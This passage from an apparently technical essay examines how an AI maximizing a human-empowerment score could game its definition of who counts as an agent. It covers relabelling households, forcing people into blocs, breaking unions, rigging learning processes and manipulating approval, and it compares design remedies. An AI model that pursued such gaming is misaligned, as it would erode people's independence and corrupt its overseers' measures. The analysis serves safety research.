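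*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded alternative, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Two unrelated mice, treated as one system that wants both pieces of cheese, would score 0.56 bits if each went towards its cheese 80 per cent of the time. Choosing the units with the highest scores would therefore favour large units too.

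### Groups that reach judgements of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that groups such as firms and committees can be agents. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms judgements and aims as a group and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way.

A group needs more than voting to be consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara agree to replace their boiler only if it is unsafe and they can afford a new one.

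| | Is it unsafe? | Can we afford it? | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that everyone accepted. If the household voted only on the two reasons and drew the conclusion from the results, it would replace the boiler although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The household's judgement comes from its procedure and can differ from what most members think, which is one reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

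Creating such a group should be hard for an AI, because people have to adopt a procedure, follow it when they dislike the result, and notice when their decisions conflict. Matching heaters wouldn't be enough. However, the AI could offer to run the procedure, collecting the votes and announcing the conclusions. It could then influence the outcome by choosing whether people vote on the reasons or on the conclusion, since they would replace the boiler only if they voted on the reasons.

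A legal test would be easier to meet, because an AI that could file forms could register a household as a company without changing how its members decide anything. Perrier and Bennett (2025), whose paper *Position* is mainly about whether language-model systems are agents, cite List and Pettit for the point that corporations get their identity from stable institutional practices such as law. Perrier and Bennett also say that an agent's identity shouldn't dissolve under small disturbances. Applied to groups, that condition would exclude a household that counts as one agent at 1 per cent disagreement but not at 2 per cent.

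### Whether better prediction settles the matter

All these definitions need something from outside the data, such as a threshold, a penalty for size or a choice of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. To judge whether a system meets each condition, they say, an observer must first make a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call these choices a reference frame.

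Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem of boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The extended mind thesis raises the same question about a notebook and the person who uses it. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' observation that discovering an agent depends on the chosen variables. Goals are also hard to identify, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its aim. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

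Even if agency depends on the frame, some frames are better than others. Treating Ana's left and right hands as two agents, for example, would predict her behaviour poorly. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Beck and Ramstead (2025) apply a similar idea to physical objects in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They accept that a blanket only marks a possible division, and their algorithm looks for divisions that make the behaviour of the whole as simple as possible. It labels each element as inside an object, on its boundary or outside, and the labels can change over time. In small simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a cell and Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging balls.

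Selecting frames this way would limit relabelling. An AI couldn't switch from people to households merely to get a higher score, because an auditor could check which description better predicted new data. The auditor had no such standard when the only question was what the designers had meant.

It leaves open how much shorter a joint description has to be before two people count as one. Over 100 evenings, describing Ana's and Ben's heater choices separately takes 200 bits. If they differ 5 per cent of the time, describing them together takes about 132 bits, including about 3 to record how often they differ (the standard length for one extra number estimated from n observations is ½ log₂ n bits). If they differ 40 per cent of the time, the joint description is slightly longer after 100 evenings but shorter after a year, at about 724 bits against 730. With enough data, a joint description is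 shorter for any two people whose choices are related at all. Somebody still has to decide how much shorter it must be for them to count as a household, which means choosing another threshold.

The AI can also change which description predicts best. When the housemates' disagreement falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the joint description really improves, and an honest auditor would confirm it. If Ben always does what Ana tells him, describing the household as one unit predicts very well, whether he obeys out of trust or fear. None of the objects in Beck and Ramstead's simulations stood to gain from how the algorithm labelled it, but an AI that maximized P would stand to gain from the labelling.

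Judging descriptions by how well they predict therefore stops the AI from choosing freely among descriptions of the same facts, but the AI can still change the facts. How much protection remains depends on which facts a definition uses.

| What makes Ana and Ben one unit | An easy way to bring it about | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Their choices match | Send both the same suggestion | Very low |
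| The flat has a Markov blanket | Use the flat's blanket instead of theirs | None, if the AI can choose |
| They carry more information forward together, after a cost for size | Make each one's habits more regular | Low |
| Their decisions serve a shared outcome | Introduce a joint bill | Low, unless researchers correct the method |
| The law treats them as one body | Register a company | Low |
| They reach and keep to joint judgements | Get them to adopt a procedure and follow it for months | High |

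The definitions that rely on observed regularities are the easiest for the AI to shift, because regular behaviour is easy to encourage. Experiments that change the consequences for one person at a time are harder for the AI to manipulate, if someone else chooses the variables and runs the experiments. If the AI only predicts how Ben would react, the result again depends on the AI's own model.

Making Ana and Ben difficult to merge doesn't guarantee that they are safe. To merge them under the strictest definition, the AI would have to change how they make decisions together, and with P at stake it might consider that worthwhile. They could ignore a heating suggestion the next evening, but after months of following a joint procedure, Ben might find it much harder to go back to deciding for himself.

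## Definitions that keep units out of the AI's reach

An AI that reads its units from data can gain by changing what the data show. Designers could prevent this by defining the units in a way that the AI's actions don't affect, or by choosing a score that stays the same however the AI groups people. In each of the six cases used to compare these approaches, the AI maximizes P at ξ = 1 and brings about the change described. Except in the union case, Ana and Ben start with 1 bit each, so P is 0 if the AI counts them separately.

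- **Relabelling:** the model starts to count Ana and Ben as one household, and nothing else changes.
- **Dependency:** a route-finder raises Ben's control from 1 bit to 3 but would leave him with none if it vanished.
- **Forced bloc:** the central controller gives Ana 3 bits and leaves Ben with none.
- **Broken union:** ten workers have 1 bit each over their own affairs and share 1 more bit, whether a strike takes place. The AI makes a strike impossible.
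- **Birth:** Ana has a child after fertility treatment that the AI arranged, and the child has 1 bit.
- **Free cooperative:** Ana and Ben set up a workshop with the AI's help, which gives each of them a second bit. Both wanted it, and either can leave.

### A fixed list of persons

A *fixed roster* is a list of persons that the designers draw up in advance and the AI can't alter, like the one in Heitzig and Potham's objective. The AI gains nothing by relabelling under a fixed roster. The forced bloc lowers P by 0.17 and the cooperative raises it by 1, and most people would want both results.

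The roster determines who counts, but how much control each person has depends on what the others do. If the AI changes how Ben behaves, it changes Ana's score too. This is partly deliberate. In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham list better human coordination and cooperation among the effects they want the AI to have, so a score that never responded to restructuring would defeat their purpose.

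The light on the stairs shows how the AI can raise its score without changing the list. The light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If Ana and Ben both use their switches unpredictably, each has 0 bits of capacity, and P is −1. If the AI persuades Ben to leave his switch alone, Ana can choose whether the light is on, so she has 1 bit and P rises to −0.58. If the AI persuades Ana to leave hers alone as well, each of them could control the light while the other does nothing, so both have 1 bit and P is 0. This is the AI's best score, even though nobody is touching the switches.

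Physical obstruction works in the same way. In one of the layouts Yang and colleagues studied, an assistant moved boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user headed that way. They also prove a general condition. An assistant leaves the bystander less empowered than a reference assistant would if it helps the user at the bystander's expense so often that the losses outweigh any gains from its other actions. Listing the bystander changes the assistant's objective, but the assistant can still trade one listed person's control for another's.

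Goal-attainment power also needs a list of goals, and the AI could try to influence that list too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by setting each goal's probability before the interaction begins, so it doesn't depend on what the robot does.

The child in the birth case is not on the roster, so the AI has no reason to prevent the birth. It also has no reason to protect the child's control afterwards, which puts the child in the same position as Yang and colleagues' bystander. If the designers instead let the AI add newcomers to the roster, the birth lowers P by 0.58, or by 1 if the child has no control at first. An AI that could influence whether people have children would then have a reason to discourage births.

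### The units as they were, or as they would have been

A roster of persons leaves out groups, so designers who want to count unions or families could record the whole partition instead. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the choice with an agent that must maximize whatever reward function is written in an envelope. If the agent must use what was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the function. If it must use what will be there an hour from now, it can write its own. If it must use what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a message but gains nothing by doing so.

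For units, the first instruction uses the partition that existed before deployment, the second uses the current one, and the third uses the one that would have existed without the AI.

Keeping the partition from before deployment protects the union much better than a roster does. If the AI already counted the ten workers as one unit, making a strike impossible lowers that unit from 11 bits to 10, and P by one bit. With a roster, P falls by only 0.001, assuming each worker's colleagues are equally likely to join a strike or not. But the old partition also preserves mistakes. If the model counted Ana and Ben as a household on the day of deployment, the controller on Ana's phone raises P from 2 to 3. It would still do so years later, after they had fallen out and moved to different towns, if the AI could still move control from one to the other.

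Using the old partition only for scoring also has different effects from penalizing departures from it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested penalties for departures from a baseline on simulated robots. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. A robot that loses points when it can no longer restore the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. An AI with a similar penalty for changes to the partition would have a reason to prevent weddings, even those it did nothing to bring about.

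Comparing the world with what would have happened without the AI removes that reason, since the wedding would have taken place anyway. Krakovna and colleagues found a different problem with this baseline. Their robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break. It did this because it was penalized for departing from what would have happened without it, and saving the vase was such a departure.

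A partition taken from the world without the AI could also leave people out. Suppose the AI saves Ben's life by calling an ambulance. Ben is dead in the world without the AI, so that world's partition no longer includes him, and the AI has no reason to care how much control he has. If the designers also penalized departures from that world, the AI would lose points for as long as Ben lived. The designers could keep everyone who was alive at deployment on the list, but people born later could still be left out. The no-AI partition also gets harder to estimate with time, since after ten years nobody can say who would have married whom.

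Krakovna and colleagues solve the vase problem by comparing each state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at just its last step. This works well for penalties, because the robot is penalized once for each change, but it would fail as a way of choosing units. Suppose the AI merges Ana and Ben on Monday. Tuesday's score uses the units that would have existed had the AI done nothing on Monday, so the AI gains nothing. But Wednesday's score uses the units that would have existed had it done nothing on Tuesday, and those already include the merger, so P still rises by 2, a day late.

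### Learning the units without steering the answer

A frozen list of units keeps any errors it starts with, so designers might prefer an AI that continues to learn who counts as a unit but can't influence the answer to its own advantage. Armstrong and colleagues studied this problem for reward functions. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker can earn a reward of 10 and a doctor a reward of 1. A child who knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor" can choose their own reward by choosing whom to ask.

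A learning process is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Their paper doesn't discuss units, so applying the idea to a partition is an adaptation. Reward functions can be averaged and partitions can't, so the condition has to concern probabilities. For each possible partition, the quantity

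Σ P(h | π) · P(partition | h)

must be the same for every policy π, where h runs over everything that might happen. The condition must also hold from any later point in the process. If the AI could ask either Ana or Ben whether they are a household, and it knew that only Ana would say yes, the process would be riggable. The AI would ask Ana and raise P from 0 to 2.

A riggable process can also give the AI a reason not to ask. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a small grid where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked one of them, the agent valued each career at half its reward, so it went straight for the money. It counted this as a score of 4.9, but the score was −0.1 under the reward function its mother would have named. Similarly, an AI that gave even odds to "household" and "two people" would count an average P of 1. If it expected both housemates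 to answer "two people", asking would lower that by a point.

An AI may still be able to manipulate an unriggable process by choosing when each answer comes up. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that can swap which side it wants to win before a coin toss decides its colour. The odds stay even, but the program now has to lose on purpose, which is easier. To apply this to units, suppose power cuts leave Ana and Ben with no control on half of all days. The model counts them as one household during a cut, when they huddle in one room, and as two people otherwise. P is 0 on both kinds of day. If the AI could reverse this rule in advance, the probability of "household" would still be one half, but P would be −1 during cuts and 2 on other days, for an average of 0.5.

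An uninfluenceable learning process rules out gains from changing who counts as one agent. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the answer it would have given under some default policy. For units, that leads back to the partition that would exist in a world without the AI, or with a more passive one.

An answer that the AI can't influence can still be wrong. Let q be the probability that Ana and Ben count as a household, and suppose the AI can't change it. The controller lowers P by 0.17 if they are two people and raises it by 1 if they are a household, so the AI gains on average whenever q is above about 15 per cent. Genuine uncertainty about whether two people are one unit can therefore be enough to justify taking Ben's heater away.

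### Ignoring effects that run through the boundary

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change how the AI evaluates its actions rather than how the units are defined. They call part of the world *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. The AI then scores each action by its effects along every causal path except those that pass through the delicate part.

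In the simplest test of path-specific agents, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person would stay there whatever it did. Pushing the person doesn't raise that score, so the agent takes the long route.

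If the delicate part is the partition, the heating assistant evaluates the controller while keeping Ana and Ben as two people. Its score would fall from 0 to −0.17, so it doesn't install the controller. The same calculation that revealed the incentive can be used to remove it. This approach also handles births fairly well. When the AI decides whether to arrange the treatment, it assumes that the list of people won't change, so the child doesn't count for or against doing so. Later decisions can include the child once they exist, but until then the AI gives no weight to what the child will need.

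However, a path-specific agent will use a change that it had no reason to cause. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. Similarly, if Ana and Ben began sharing an account for their own reasons, and the model therefore counted them as a household, the assistant would start its next calculation from that household. Installing the controller would then raise P from 2 to 3.

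The method therefore relies on the delicate part being stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes seldom disturb it in harmful ways. Farquhar and colleagues simulate a case where it is unstable, a recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Units based on matching behaviour look similarly unstable. An assistant could give two housemates the same heating advice simply because it was good, and their choices would still converge.

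Designers must also specify how the delicate part would have behaved otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, applying a rule for how that part usually changes, or assuming it stays as it is now. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, so the AI needs a model of what would have happened. An AI that ignores its influence on something also has no reason to improve it. If the designers made Ben's sense of direction delicate, the route-finder would gain nothing by eroding it or by teaching him the streets.

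### The worst grouping, or all of them

The designers could score every allowed partition and give the AI the lowest result, instead of choosing one partition. Relabelling would then be useless, because the score would always come from the partition least favourable to the AI.

Under P, the lowest result nearly always comes from the finest partition, in which each person is a separate unit. Suppose two units have a and b bits, and would have c bits if merged. Merging them replaces 2^(−a) + 2^(−b) in the sum with 2^(−c). If c is at least as large as both a and b, the new term is no bigger than the smaller of the old ones, so the sum falls and P rises. In that case, splitting a group always lowers P. Repeated splitting ends at individuals, so the rule reduces to a roster of persons.

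The exception is a group that can achieve less than its members can separately. When Ana and Ben each named a dinner without consulting the other, each had −1 bit of goal-attainment power and the household had −3. P was therefore −2 when they counted as two agents and −3 when they counted as one, so the household was the worst partition. This can't happen with capacity, because a group can always do what one of its members could do.

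The definition of "allowed" also has to exclude partitions that divide a person. If the AI's model could treat Ana at work and Ana at home as two agents, splitting her would lower the score further. The effect of the worst-case rule also depends on the aggregate. With the sum of square roots, the worst partition of independent people is a single bloc containing everyone. That bloc's score depends only on the total number of bits, so the worst-case rule would remove the aversion to inequality that the square roots were meant to provide.

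Another possibility is to count every group at once, as Heitzig and Potham suggest in their footnote. They don't give a formula, but the simplest extension adds a term to the sum for each group. Three independent people with 1 bit each form seven groups:

| Size of group | Number of groups | Bits per group | Contribution per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
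| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The contributions add up to 2.375, and the score is −log₂ 2.375, or −1.25. Relabelling can't change the score, because the sum already includes every way of grouping the three.

If the score includes a term for a group, coordination can change that term, which may give the AI more reason to impose coordination. In the dinner example, the "follow the first" rule, under which Ben repeats whatever Ana says, raised P by 0.68 when only the two people were counted. When the household is counted too, the sum falls from 2 + 2 + 8 to ½ + 2 + ½, and P rises by 2. The AI's reward for making Ben follow Ana is then about three times as large, though Ben has no more say than before. The AI would still do slightly better by letting a coin toss decide who leads.

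Counting every group also weakens the protection for people with little control. Heitzig and Potham proved that at ξ = 1, no gain for one person can make up for another's loss of their last bit, but that no longer holds when groups count too. Ana and Ben with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ + ¼, or 1.25. With the central controller, Ana contributes ⅛, Ben contributes 1 and the household contributes ⅛. The total is also 1.25, so the AI is indifferent. If the controller offered 16 combinations instead of eight, the total would be lower, at 1.125, and the AI would install it. This happens because every group containing Ana benefits from her gain, so her gain is counted more than once.

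A higher ξ restores some of the protection. At ξ = 2, only gains for three or more other people can make up for the loss. Under Heitzig and Potham's original formula, even gains for three are not enough.

Ten people can form 1,023 groups, and for a town of 1,024 residents the number of possible groups has 309 digits. If people were independent, designers could multiply 1 + 2^(−I) over everyone and subtract 1 instead of evaluating each group separately. But designers would want to count groups because people are not independent.

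### The six cases compared

The next table shows how much the AI's score changes when it brings about each case. A positive number means it has a reason to do so. In the broken union case, the ten workers initially count as one unit. In the row for an unriggable process, the people are equally likely to count as one unit or as separate ones, and the AI can't change those odds. The coalition score is calculated as if each person outside a group is as likely to join a strike as not.

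| How the AI counts | Relabelling | Dependency | Forced bloc | Broken union | Birth | Free cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units the model finds at the time | +2 | +0.68 | +3 | −13.3 | −0.58 | +4 |
| Fixed roster of persons | 0 | +0.68 | −0.17 | −0.001 | 0 | +1 |
| Units before deployment | 0 | +0.68 | −0.17 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Units in a world without the AI | 0 | +0.68 | −0.17 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
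| Unriggable process | 0 | +1.34 | +0.42 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Path-specific objective | 0 | +0.68 | −0.17 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Worst partition | 0 | +0.68 | −0.17 | −0.001 | −0.58 | +1 |
| Every coalition | 0 | +0.86 | 0 | −0.009 | −0.93 | +1.15 |

Every alternative to the definition in the first row removes the gain from relabelling without giving the AI a reason to obstruct the cooperative. None of them discourages dependence on the AI, so the AI still has to plan for its own failure, whichever units it uses.

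The union is least protected when the AI counts individuals. Including every coalition makes the loss nine times as large as with a roster, but still less than a hundredth of a bit, because the few groups large enough to organize a strike have little weight compared with hundreds of smaller ones. The definition in the first row protects the union strongly, but only because P rewards unions of any kind, including forced ones.

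Three of the rows are identical because they describe a single decision, but the definitions give different results later. An AI that keeps the units from before deployment never counts the cooperative as a unit. An AI that uses the units that would exist without it counts the cooperative only if Ana and Ben would have founded it anyway. A path-specific AI can start counting the cooperative at the next decision, and after that it no longer has a reason to stop Ana from taking control of the workshop from Ben.

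### Who may change the list

Any list that the AI can't change will eventually be out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with preferences. An AI that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can lock them in, even when the person has good reasons to change their mind. A frozen partition would lock in the families and firms that existed when it was made, and a frozen roster would leave out everyone born later.

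The natural remedy is to let people, rather than the AI, change who counts as one agent. Parents could register a child, and workers could register a union. People know things about their own relationships that no sensor can measure, and the main difference between a cooperative and a forced bloc is that the cooperative's members chose it. Fixing every rule in advance would take away that choice.

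But if people can alter a process while the AI is running, the AI can influence the process through them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such a process will almost certainly be riggable. If Ana and Ben can register as a household, an AI that maximizes P gains 2 points if they sign. *MONA* (2025) contains a related proof about a training method that rewards an AI for approval of each action instead of for the action's later results. Under this method, the AI has no incentive to control later states, but it still has an incentive to control the approval.

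Approval given afterwards is even less reliable. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values each exposure at −100 now, but would value it at +100 once he believed the theories. An AI that adds up the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Ben might likewise refuse to join a bloc today but defend it after a year as a member.

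Carroll and colleagues' strictest rule allows only policies that every version of the person, including every version the AI could produce, likes at least as much as inaction. Ben as he is now would veto the bloc, and his later approval couldn't override that veto. But if a person could change in almost any way, some version of them will object to almost any policy. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences and found that each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

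Designers could reduce the problem by keeping permission separate from scoring. Ana and Ben's approval would decide whether the AI may help them set up a joint account, but the AI would go on scoring them as two people whatever they signed. Signing would then not in itself raise the AI's score. The AI would still have an incentive to get their approval for any restructuring that raised their individual scores, including "follow the first", so someone else should ask for it, and should ask Ben without Ana present. Additions to the roster need more care, because every new person changes P. A registrar could add the child, while the AI evaluated each decision using the roster at the time of that decision.

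Another way to weaken the incentive is to stop maximizing. Heitzig and Potham suggest in an appendix that an AI could pursue its user's goals while treating the current level of long-term human power as a lower limit. Such an AI gains nothing from raising P for its own sake, but it still needs a roster. If the limit were a P of 0 and the AI could relabel Ana and Ben as a household, their P would become 2, and the AI could take away both heaters without crossing the limit.
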